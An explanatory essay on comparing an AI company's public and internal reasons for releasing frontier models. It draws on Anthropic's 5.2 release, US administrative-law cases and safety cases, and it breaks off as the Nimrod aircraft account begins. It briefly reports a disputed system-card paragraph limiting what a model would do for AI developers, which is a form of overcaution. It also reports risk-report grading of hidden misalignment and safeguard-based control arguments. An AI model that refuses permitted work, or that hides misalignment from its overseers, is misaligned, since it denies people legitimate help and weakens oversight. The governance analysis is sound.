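# Public and internal reasons for deploying frontier AI models

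## Who a deployment decision is explained to, and in which documents

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The company that builds one has to decide whether to deploy it (put it into use) externally, with customers and the public, or internally, with its own staff and systems. Companies explain these decisions in announcements, technical documents and regulatory filings, and debate them in meetings, memos and messages that outsiders rarely see. Governments still leave much of the judgement to the companies, so outsiders assess a release largely by the reasons the company gives for it. It therefore matters whether those reasons drove the decision, and how outsiders could tell.

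On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are two configurations of the same model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access to it. Executives, staff, directors, outside reviewers, regulators, investors and the public each had some account of the risks, though several of the documents containing these accounts cover more than this release.

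### Inside the company

The executives who make the deployment decision see the most information. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Staff experts draft a risk report, which periodically assesses the catastrophic risks of the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the criticism and make the final decision. The drafters have no official reason to withhold anything at this stage, although they may leave out what they did not test or preferred not to raise. Someone who misstates a result in this internal process ordinarily risks dismissal rather than prosecution.

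At least 200 employees then receive the full report, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff receives a lightly redacted version. Employees who suspect a breach of the policy can report it anonymously, and they don't have to report it to the officer who runs the policy.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are normally informed after the executives have approved the report. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), elect a majority of the board. Explicit approval from both bodies is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk a company's model adds beyond what other developers' models already impose. Anthropic is incorporated under Delaware law, which protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them, so the officers are mainly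 to blame if a board paper is false.

All of this is procedure. It leaves open what anyone actually argued about version 5.2.

### Outside the company

Outside reviewers fall between the internal and public audiences. When Anthropic commissions a full review of a risk report, the reviewers get a version with redactions only for legal reasons. They may publish their disagreements but not confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Anthropic selects the reviewers, with the trust's approval, and calls the practice an experiment. For version 5.2, the nonprofit evaluator METR and Britain's AI Security Institute examined the model, and Anthropic included sections on their work in its own release document. When the company summarises its examiners' work in this way, it can introduce errors. In April 2026, a day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model,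 Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report.

Regulators receive documents that the public may see late or never. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission a draft prospectus for a share sale. The public could not read the prospectus until 26 October. Where AI safety laws require more than Anthropic's own policy covers, the company responds in separate compliance documents. Lawyers and compliance staff generally write such documents to meet the statute's specific requirements, so the documents can leave out facts that the statute doesn't require. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime.

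Investors have the prospectus, the most heavily policed of these documents. The chief executive and most of the directors must sign it. The SEC does not vouch for its accuracy, but buyers of the shares can sue over a material misstatement or omission, and a wilful falsehood is a crime. These penalties encourage companies to warn of everything, since a company that has warned of a loss is harder to sue when the loss occurs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. The risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the chance that Anthropic will become less able to measure its models' alignment, meaning how far they pursue the aims their developer intends.

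Readers disagreed about how candid the prospectus was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company said little about the risks to everyone else. That second complaint applies to prospectuses in general, since they exist to tell shareholders what could cost them money.

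The public gets two documents. One is the announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which opens with a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, output up to 30% faster, and a price of $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). One clause in the opening gives the reason for general release, which is that Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer it to all users. A section on safety comes later. The post is an advertisement as well as an explanation, and the ordinary law on deceptive marketing applies to it.

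The longer document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, traces the form to the "model cards" that researchers proposed in 2019, short documents on a trained model's intended use and performance. A system card also covers the filters and usage rules that apply when customers use the model, and the reasoning behind the release. Developers use the names loosely, and Google DeepMind often publishes similar material as a "model card". Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that adoption is uneven across the industry. The developer writes the card, picks the tests and decides what to withhold. California's SB 53 adds civil penalties for materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

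Samadi separates the kinds of evidence that go into a card. A benchmark score supports a claim about one task. Testers who get around a safeguard show that the weakness exists, but not how common it is. A note that a safety committee reviewed the release shows only that a review took place. Blending these kinds of evidence in smooth prose is a problem because readers see the conclusion but not how it was reached.

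In one biology exercise with version 5.2, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the new model had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but asked how much higher the number would have had to be to change that conclusion. He rejected a second judgement, that the model stays below the threshold for automating AI research, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times. Anthropic's policy counts a doubling in the pace of capability progress, not in researchers' productivity, as crossing that threshold, so an estimate of faster research does not by itself show that the model crossed it. An outsider could dispute this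 judgement only because the card set it out.

Disclosures can also be hard to find in a long document. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash within hours of the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It centred on one paragraph, deep in the 319-page system card, about limits on what the model would do for AI developers. Anthropic had disclosed the limits, but few customers would have found them unaided.

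### Stated and operative reasons

A stated reason is one the company gives a particular audience for its decision. An operative reason is one that motivated the people who made the decision. The same reason can be both, and in a fully honest account the stated reasons are also operative. A post hoc rationalisation is a reason given after the decision that played no part in making it. A pretext is a stated reason given to conceal the operative one.

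Suppose executives approve a release because their largest customer is waiting for it. Afterwards, a writer in the press office reads the test results, finds them good, and writes that they led to the release. That is a post hoc rationalisation, though the writer may believe it. It would be a pretext if the executives had told the writer to cite the tests so that nobody would ask about the customer. In either case, the tests may be excellent and the release safe. A reason can justify a decision without having caused it. A system card can help a good deal in judging whether a release was justified, but it offers little evidence of what caused the decision, since the people who made the decision control the text.

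### Four kinds of difference

Accounts for different audiences can diverge in four ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of difference | Inside the company | Outside the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortening: same reasons, less detail | A 40-page memo on twelve tests, all passed, recommends release | "The model passed all twelve of our safety tests." |
| Difference in confidence: same conclusion, more certainty outside | "The filter will probably hold. I'd put it at four in five." | "The filter reliably blocks dangerous requests." |
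| Omission: a material reason or fact left out | "A rival launches on Friday, so we go on Thursday and run the last two tests next month." | A list of the completed tests, with no word about the other two |
| Contradiction: the accounts cannot both be true | "The testing team asked for a delay and we overruled them." | "Every team that tested the model supported release." |

Every summary leaves out detail, which is dishonest only if the detail would change a reasonable reader's mind.

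Omissions vary the most. A company that withholds instructions for attacking its own model is protecting people, and it can tell readers that it has left them out. Leaving out the two postponed tests is different, because readers may assume from a list of completed tests that no others were planned, so true statements can leave them with a false belief.

Confidence is harder to judge from outside. Hedges disappear as a text passes through editors, even when no one intends to deceive. Overstatement becomes dishonest when the speaker knows that the evidence is weaker than the wording suggests. In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic calls one severe form of hidden misalignment "very unlikely". It bases this on four narrower claims, grading two of them "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate grounds can together support a strong conclusion, but a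 reader who saw only the conclusion would not know what the grounds were.

When two accounts contradict each other, at least one is false. Showing that someone lied also requires showing what they knew, because the press officer who wrote "every team" may have asked one manager and believed the answer.

### Many deciders, mixed motives

A decision to release a model may have no single "real reason". Three executives might all vote yes, one because the tests went well, one because a rival is close behind and one because a contract requires it. An email from the second executive would prove only that competition mattered to that executive, but a journalist could easily report it as the company's motive.

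A majority of a group can accept each reason for a decision even though a majority rejects the decision itself, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara agree that they should release a model only if the tests were adequate and the safeguards will hold. Ann believes both, Ben believes only that the tests were adequate, and Cara believes only that the safeguards will hold. If they vote on each point separately, both pass two to one and they release the model, but if they vote on the release itself, Ben and Cara vote against it and it fails. A public statement that "we judged the tests adequate and the safeguards sound" would accurately report the separate votes, even though only Ann believed both parts of it.

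Commercial motives matter less than critics tend to assume, because the strength of an argument that a model is safe depends on its evidence, not on what the person making it hopes to earn. Companies sometimes state commercial and safety aims together. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had tuned its safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". Caution can also be good for business. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as too risky for general release, Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, observed that the stance might benefit the company in the long run. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has a legal duty to weigh its stockholders' financial interests alongside the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose,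 so its charter requires some attention to money.

Motive affects how people gather evidence. A team that wants to ship has less reason to run another test after a good result than after a bad one. Where the record allows it, a useful check is whether the company would have released the model even if the safety tests had gone badly. If so, safety was not one of its actual reasons for the release, even if the published argument was sound.

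### How inside reasons become known

Lawsuits produce the richest material because courts can compel a company to hand over messages from the time of the decision, before anyone knew how it would turn out, and can make witnesses testify under oath. But each side's lawyers quote what helps their client, and a settlement may end the case before the context of those quotes becomes public. Staff who expect a lawsuit also write less down.

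A leaked document is similarly immediate but has had fewer checks. The leaker chooses what to include and may leave out the reply that answered an alarming message. Former employees can supply that context because they were there, but they speak from memory, and some have a grievance, shares in the company, or a contract that limits what they may disclose. People who left in protest also have more reason to talk than people who thought the decision was fine. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly, which removes one of these distortions but not the others.

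Reviewers with inside access can read documents written at the time of the decision, and they are not trying to win a case. But the company decides whether to let them in and usually sets the scope of their work, and confidentiality may cover the detail that would settle a dispute.

A company's later corrections are credible because they are admissions, but the company chooses what to admit and how serious to call it. Anthropic's policy updates (2026) record that in October 2024 the company acknowledged finishing a round of evaluations three days late and running some without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It had already described the second problem in an internal report, so some staff had read about it before the public did. The company judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. Corrections can also come quickly. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Fable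 5 two days after release, including its account of the disputed limits for AI developers.

All these routes favour companies that stay quiet. Anthropic's 2024 lapses are documented, with dates, because the company had published a policy and then checked its own compliance. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks. A developer without a framework can have no lapses of this kind on record. Similarly, a company that nobody has sued has had no court order to disclose its email. If no internal document has surfaced from a developer, its private reasons may match its public ones, or nobody with access may have had cause to talk.

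## How courts test an agency's reasons, and the 2019 census case

American courts have compared officials' stated reasons with the records behind their decisions for more than eighty years. They do so mostly under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires a court to set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The act applies only to federal agencies, so AI companies don't have to satisfy it. But judges have had to work out which reasons count, which documents to read and when to doubt an official's word, and the same questions arise when a company releases a model.

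An invented company, Larch, shows how each rule might apply. Larch releases a model in March, and its chief executive signs a memo that gives one reason for the release. In the company's tests, a filter stopped 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks.

### Reasons given at the time, and reasons added later

The rule on the timing of reasons comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. The final plan would have converted those shares into stock with a book value well above what the managers had paid. The Commission found no fraud or concealment but approved the plan only on condition that the managers surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles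 that courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

The Court found no such ban in the earlier cases. The Commission's lawyers also argued that the agency's long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule even where each purchase was fair. Justice Frankfurter accepted that the Commission might have had the power to act on that ground. But it hadn't done so, and the Court measured its action "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

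Appeal courts are more lenient with lower courts, and uphold a correct result even if the judge reached it for the wrong reason. Frankfurter explained that the Commission's order was different because Congress had given the Commission the job of deciding what was fair to investors. If judges upheld the order on a policy ground that the Commission had never adopted, they would be making the policy themselves.

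Justice Black, dissenting, thought the exercise was pointless because the Commission had full power to do what it did and the Court was only making it "use more words". Later events partly support him. The Commission reconsidered and again refused the managers equal treatment, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. This time, however, the refusal rested on a judgement that the Commission had actually made.

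Suppose outside testers show in April that Larch's filter is easy to bypass. Larch replies that the release was safe anyway, because rival models already give the same help. This argument from marginal risk may be a good reason to leave the model on sale. But under *Chenery*, Larch could not use it to defend the March decision, which rested on the filter.

*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) applied the rule to reasons that officials add after a decision. In 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the department, ended DACA, a programme that protected from deportation some people who had been brought to the country as children. She wrote that the programme was unlawful. After a court found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memo. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Dream Deferred* (2020), Nielsen essentially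 repeated Duke's conclusion and added two justifications that the government had relied on in litigation. She could have explained the original reasoning more fully or made a new decision to end the programme for new reasons, but she did neither. The Court disregarded the added justifications. The Constitutional Law Reporter quotes Chief Justice Roberts's summary of the rule, which holds an agency to "the reasons it gave when it acted".

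Justice Kavanaugh disagreed. According to Oyez's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, he thought the Court should have focused on Nielsen's memo, which he considered a reasonable explanation of the decision. He had a point, because Nielsen ran the department and was answerable for the policy, unlike a lawyer looking for arguments. But readers can't easily tell whether someone held a reason all along or adopted it later because it helped in court.

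Judges therefore use "post hoc rationalisation" more broadly than the previous section did, to cover any reason that an agency first offers after acting, even one that did influence the decision. An official who sincerely held a reason but never wrote it down cannot rely on it later. But outsiders can apply the test by comparing two dated documents, without knowing what anyone was thinking. If Larch's new head of safety published a longer account of the filter tests in June, it would count as an elaboration, but if she argued that the model helps defenders more than attackers, Larch would have to make the decision again before relying on that reason.

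### The record at the moment of decision

A court can do little with a rule about reasons unless it also knows what information the official had when deciding. *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, a 1971 Supreme Court case, concerned a six-lane motorway that would destroy 26 acres of a park in Memphis. Congress had forbidden the Secretary of Transportation to fund roads through parks if a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. The Secretary approved the route without explaining why no alternative would do. When conservation groups sued, the government defended his decision with sworn statements prepared for the lawsuit.

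The Court rejected those statements as an inadequate basis for review and sent the case back. It told the trial judge to use the full administrative record, meaning the material the Secretary had before him when he decided. If the judge couldn't determine his reasoning from the record, the judge could ask for an explanation or even require the officials involved to testify. Officials who write down their findings at the time get much more protection from questioning, so agencies have a reason to keep good records.

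For Larch, the record would be the material the chief executive had on the day of the March release. If that material included a February draft in which testers described ways around the filter, the draft would be part of the record even if Larch left it out of the system card. A test result from April, however good, would not be, because it could not have influenced the decision.

The rule has a practical weakness because the agency assembles its own record, and courts generally assume the record is complete unless something suggests otherwise.

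### What makes reasoning arbitrary

Once a court has the agency's reasons and the record, it still has to judge whether the record supports the reasons. The usual test comes from the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the federal road safety agency had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which close around the passenger on their own. It estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981 the agency cancelled the order before it took effect.

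The agency no longer expected the rule to bring much safety benefit for its cost of about $1 billion. It had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and people could detach most of those belts and leave them off. This was a reason to reject detachable belts, but the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone, and the Court found the cancellation arbitrary.

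The opinion lists four faults that normally make a decision arbitrary:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had.
- The explanation is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of view could account for it.

The standard is deliberately lenient. Judges may not substitute their own preferences for the agency's, and they will accept a poorly written explanation if they can follow the reasoning. But an agency that reverses a settled policy must give a reasoned analysis of the change.

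Most of this applies easily to Larch. If the company never considered giving the model first to a small group of security firms, it may have missed an important option. If its own testers broke the filter in a third of attempts when they rephrased their requests, the 99% figure runs counter to the evidence. If Larch had promised the year before not to release such a model without an outside review, it owes an explanation for dropping the promise. The first fault is harder to apply, because no legislature has told Larch what it may consider. The nearest substitute is Larch's own safety framework, if it has one and the framework rules out certain considerations.

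Four justices in *State Farm* disagreed with part of the ruling. Pierce (2026) recounts that Justice Rehnquist pointed to the change of administration between the two decisions. He thought a newly elected government may reasonably weigh a regulation's costs and benefits differently. In his view, an agency still had to look at the evidence, but two administrations could reach different decisions from the same evidence and both be reasonable.

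### Why courts rarely ask about motive

None of these tests requires a judge to decide whether an official was sincere. Courts avoid that question with the help of several doctrines.

Under the presumption of regularity, a court assumes that officials have done their jobs properly until someone shows otherwise. In *Overton Park* the Supreme Court said that the presumption doesn't protect a decision from "thorough, probing, in-depth review", so it affects who has to produce evidence more than how closely a judge examines the decision.

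The rule against questioning officials about their thinking takes its name from *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a dispute over the rates that livestock traders could charge. Lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture in court about how he had studied the evidence and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court said this should never have happened and compared it to cross-examining a judge about a verdict. *Overton Park* allowed an exception. Where officials made findings at the time, a challenger can question them only after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". The challenger therefore needs considerable evidence of bad faith before being allowed to question the officials, whose testimony would be the best evidence of it.

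The deliberative process privilege similarly allows an agency to withhold drafts, recommendations and staff opinions that came before a decision, on the theory that people advise more frankly when they expect their advice to stay private. Transcripts of Federal Reserve meetings offer some evidence on whether they do. The privilege generally doesn't cover the final explanation or purely factual material, and a judge can override it if a litigant's need is great enough. Many courts don't consider privileged papers part of the administrative record, so a challenger may never learn that staff wrote a memo against the decision.

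If Larch were an agency, a judge would review its release memo and test results, and if they were consistent, the case would usually end there. A rumour that its chief executive had already promised the March date to a customer would not be enough for the court to order access to the company's email.

### The citizenship question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. Census takers had last asked every household in 1950. The only reason Ross gave was that the Department of Justice had requested better data on citizens of voting age to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Among other things, that law protects minority voters from having their influence diluted when states draw electoral districts.

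The Census Bureau, part of Ross's department, opposed the idea. It recommended getting the data from existing government records and predicted that the question would reduce response rates among noncitizen households by 5.1%. Census counts determine how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives and how much federal money it receives. Eighteen states sued, along with several cities and immigrant groups.

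In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice Roberts and four other Supreme Court justices first held that the evidence supported Ross's decision to ask about citizenship. Using records alone, the Bureau would have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if the census asked the question. Each method had its own errors, and the Bureau could not say how they compared in size. It also could not rule out other explanations for the lower response rates on earlier surveys. Ross had weighed these points and explained his decision, and the law gave the choice to him. Justice Breyer and three colleagues thought the question would produce less accurate data as well as an undercount, and would have struck the decision down on that ground alone.

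The case would have ended there if the court had seen only the record that the government first produced, which contained the Justice Department's letter of December 2017 and several of the Bureau's analyses. Shortly after submitting it, the government added a memo in which Ross disclosed that he had been considering the question since early 2017, and that his department had asked whether Justice would request it. The plaintiffs argued that the record was still incomplete. The trial judge ordered the government to complete it, and the two sides agreed to add over 12,000 pages of emails and other internal material.

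The justices could follow the search for a reason through these pages and later testimony. Ross started working towards a citizenship question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the record linked his interest to voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but thought it was his own job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration review office to request the question, though neither enforces the Voting Rights Act. When that failed, he had staff look into whether Ross could act without a request.

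Commerce staff suggested the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which expressed interest only after Ross had personally contacted the Attorney General. In a letter that drew heavily on material from Commerce, the division asked specifically for a census question. An agency that simply needed data might have requested the data without specifying how to collect it. Justice later declined the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of meeting the need.

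Roberts, now joined by the four justices who had disagreed with him on the evidence, found nothing improper in any single step, since new agency heads often arrive with policies in mind, sound out other agencies and ask lawyers to find a legal basis. But he wrote that the steps, taken together, did not match Ross's account of answering a routine request from another agency. The only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived". The Court sent the decision back without ruling that a citizenship question was unlawful, so Ross could have tried again with a genuine reason. But the forms were due at the printer within days, and in July the administration gave up on adding the question. The Congressional Research Service (2019) concluded that this probably made the remaining lawsuits moot.

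The Court never established why Ross wanted the question. The trial judge had found that his reasons were unrelated to voting rights but otherwise unknown, and that the plaintiffs had not proved a discriminatory motive. One can therefore show that a stated reason is false without discovering the true one.

Roberts also thought the trial judge had allowed lawyers to question officials too early, because he did so at the same hearing at which he ordered the government to complete the record. In Roberts's view, the judge should have obtained the missing documents first, and then decided whether they were strong enough evidence of bad faith to justify questioning officials. The documents turned out to justify most of the questioning, though the Court had already blocked the lawyers from questioning Ross himself.

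### The objection to judging sincerity

Justice Thomas, writing for himself and two others, objected that the Court had never struck down an agency's decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He accepted for argument's sake that a decision might fail if the stated reason "did not factor at all" into it, but he thought the evidence fell far short of showing this. In his view, it showed that Ross wanted the question before he settled on the voting-rights argument, and perhaps that he had other reasons too.

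Thomas offered innocent readings of several of the suspicious facts. The early approaches to immigration officials suggested that the policy director thought citizenship data would be useful for immigration policy. A senior Justice Department lawyer had drafted the letter, and five others had reviewed it, including the head of the voting section. The department may have refused to meet the Bureau because the Bureau's staff wanted to talk it out of the request. Ross had also changed his plan after hearing the Bureau's advice, by combining the question with government records, which would be odd if he were only pretending to consider that advice. Thomas wrote that a judge who already distrusted the administration could arrange such facts to look like a conspiracy.

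He also worried that the ruling would let opponents allege pretext against almost any important decision, since most involve political pressure, reluctant staff and contact between departments. His example was the Federal Communications Commission's 2015 rules on internet providers, which critics blamed on pressure from President Obama. Justice Alito added that any of about 1,000 trial judges might now order cabinet members to answer questions about their motives.

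The practical objection is serious, but the majority's reading of the record is better. Each of Thomas's explanations is plausible by itself, though they don't explain the order of events well. Someone who wanted the data for voting-rights enforcement would probably have approached the voting-rights lawyers first, and Ross's staff reached them after trying two other offices. Courthouse News reported that trial judges in Maryland and California came to similar conclusions about pretext, although all three courts were examining much the same events.

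The letter of December 2017 cannot have caused Ross's decision if he had made it by the middle of 2017. But if he kept an open mind until March 2018, as he implied in his memo, the letter could still have influenced him. The same uncertainty would arise at Larch. Suppose leaked messages show that the chief executive promised the March date to a large customer in January, told staff to find a safety argument, and settled on the filter after two other arguments had failed. If the promise was final, the memo is a pretext, however good the filter tests are. If the chief executive would have broken the promise had the filter failed, the tests were a real reason and the promise was an unstated one.

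### Unstated motives, and the case for giving reasons

The majority and the dissenters agreed that officials may have motives they don't mention. Roberts wrote that politics, public relations, interest groups and national security routinely influence agencies' decisions, and that a court may not reject a stated reason just because the agency might also have had an unstated one. One argument for this is that voters elect presidents to pursue policies, so an agency that ignored the election result would be less accountable. Another is that almost no decision would survive if officials had to list everything that influenced them.

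The weakness in this view is that the public can't evaluate a motive it never hears about. An agency may hide a political choice behind technical findings, and a court that checks only the findings will let the choice stand. In the census case, the demand for a respectable reason seems to have encouraged Ross's staff to look for one, since "the Secretary wants it" would not have satisfied a court.

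Legal theorists have defended the duty to give reasons on several grounds. Frederick Schauer, in *Giving Reasons* (1995), pointed out that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports, so giving one commits the giver, though not absolutely, to deciding similar cases the same way. When Larch cites a filter that stops 99% of attacks, it implies that it would release another model with the same result. If it later releases one whose filter stops 80%, it will have to explain why. A stated reason constrains the company even if it was insincere, because outsiders can use the company's own words against it.

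Jerry Mashaw argued on moral grounds in *Reasoned Administration* (2007) that an authority that exercises power over people without explaining itself treats them as objects to manage, rather than as people who can understand and dispute a reason. Contrived reasons fail by this standard too, because they invite people to argue about something that had no bearing on the decision. Roberts came close to this argument when he wrote that reasons exist so that courts and "the interested public" can scrutinise them.

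Courts uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never mentioned, and they uphold lower courts' decisions even when the reasons given were wrong. In *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, Kevin Stack explains why courts are stricter with agencies. He thinks distrust of agencies' lawyers is only part of the reason, and he bases his argument on the structure of government. Agencies exercise power that Congress has delegated to them, and requiring them to state their grounds helps ensure that the officials who hold that power use it themselves and stay within its terms.

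### Judging a company by these rules

These arguments apply to companies to different degrees. Schauer's applies to anyone who gives reasons in public. Mashaw's applies in part. A company can't tax or imprison anyone, but releasing a dangerous model can endanger people who never agreed to use it. Stack's hardly applies, because Congress has not delegated any power to release models to AI companies.

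The simplest rules are the most useful for judging a company's reasons. An observer can check when each reason first appeared and discount those given only after criticism. The observer can also ask what the decision-makers had read by the release date, whether they considered the obvious alternatives, whether their conclusion fitted their own test results, and whether they explained any change from an earlier policy. None of this requires a theory of anyone's motives, although answering the second question usually requires inside documents.

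Under *Chenery*, a court ignores late arguments partly to avoid taking over an agency's job. A member of the public deciding whether to worry about a model has no such concern, and the best argument for the model's safety is just as good if it turned up in June. The rule can be used to judge the people who decided in March, but it would be a mistake to use it to judge the model.

The protections for officials carry over less well to companies. Thomas based the presumption of regularity on the respect courts owe another branch of government, whose officers swear to uphold the Constitution. A company's executives take no such oath and have more to gain financially from a release. Under the business judgement rule in corporate law, courts generally presume that directors acted in good faith and on adequate information. But that rule limits how far directors are liable to shareholders, and gives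 the public no reason to believe a press release. Ordinary fairness about evidence still applies, so an ambiguous email should not count as proof of deceit.

The *Morgan* rule and the deliberative process privilege protect only the government. In an ordinary lawsuit, a company has narrower protections, such as the privilege for legal advice. But a company that nobody has sued can usually keep information private unless a specific statute or regulator requires disclosure, while a federal agency has to produce a record when someone with standing challenges its decision.

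Companies are still subject to the laws on misleading investors and the newer disclosure statutes for AI developers, but no court will send a model release back to the company because its explanation was contrived. Critics who accuse a company of pretext therefore have to meet the standard of the census case without the resources the plaintiffs had, such as a judge's order and 12,000 pages of internal documents. They would need dated evidence that the company decided on the release before it found the reason, and some sign that the reason could not have changed the decision.

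## Safety cases and the loss of the Nimrod aircraft

Courts test an agency's reasons after someone has sued, and they mostly let experts judge whether a product is dangerous. In industries such as nuclear power and railways, operators have to make that judgment themselves and justify it in writing, in what engineers call a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) traces the origins and spread of safety cases to disasters including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Some AI developers and governments now want safety cases for frontier models.

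### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The writer first sets the scope, which is the system, users and conditions that the argument covers. The objectives define "safe enough", and the top claim is that the system meets them. The argument breaks this claim into sub-claims and explains why the top claim follows from them. The evidence consists of observable facts, such as test results, that support the sub-claims.

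Larch, the invented company from the previous section, released its model based only on its filter having stopped 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. A safety case for the same release might look like this.

| Part | What Larch writes | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | The March version with its filter on, available to registered customers through Larch's own service, for one year | |
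| Top claim | The chance that the model enables a cyberattack costing over $1 billion is below one in 1,000 a year | Sub-claims 1 to 4 |
| Sub-claim 1 | The model could enable such an attack only by running it alone or by writing attack code for a person | A study by outside security experts |
| Sub-claim 2 | The model cannot run such an attack alone | Tests with the filter off |
| Sub-claim 3 | The filter stops people from getting working attack code | The filter stopped 99% of test requests |
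| Sub-claim 4 | Larch would find and close any way around the filter before anyone could use it for a major attack | Two practice drills |

If the first sub-claim covers every route to a major attack, the second closes one route and the last two close the other. The 99% figure is a problem, though, because an attacker can keep trying. If each request has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Larch would have to show that it suspends accounts after a few blocked requests, or that one success gives an attacker very little.

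Sub-claim 2 is an inability argument, meaning that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. Sub-claims 3 and 4 are control arguments, which rely on safeguards. Buhl and colleagues describe two other kinds of argument, one that a model reliably won't cause harm even though it could, and one that other AI systems have verified its safety. They expected early safety cases to rely on inability because developers could already test for dangerous capabilities. An inability argument fails once a model acquires the capability, and in 2024 there were no well-established methods for supporting the other three kinds.

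The objectives are also hard to test. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues consider a risk unacceptable if an event that kills at least 1,000 people has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more. Nobody can measure a probability that small by testing a model, so early cases would probably use substitutes, such as the capability thresholds in a company's safety framework. A safety case then has to justify the thresholds too, so Larch can't rely only on showing that it followed its own policy.

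A reviewer should presume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows that it is safe. This reverses the presumption of regularity that courts apply to officials.

### How a safety case should inform a decision

In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer produces the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and the people with authority decide. Inside a company, one team would write the case, a separate team would review and approve it, and senior management would use it to decide on the release. Buhl and colleagues recommend that companies commit to not deploying future generations of models until a case has passed internal review. They also want developers to start writing the case before training begins, so that gaps in the argument can influence the design, and to keep checking it after release. For example, if Larch's filter began to stop only 90% of real attacks,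 the company would have to revise the case.

A regulator can both review safety cases and make decisions based on them. In nuclear power, the regulator must approve a safety case before it grants a licence, and it often comments on early drafts. Governments could give an AI regulator the same power, or only require companies to submit their safety cases so that officials learn how developers assess risk. A regulator could also use an old safety case to judge whether a developer had been negligent.

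This approach suits a technology for which nobody can yet write good detailed rules, but it relies heavily on the reviewer's judgement. A weak case may pass, and outsiders may struggle to tell because the documents are long, technical and often partly secret. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

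### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot-air duct in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression and was inaccessible to the crew.

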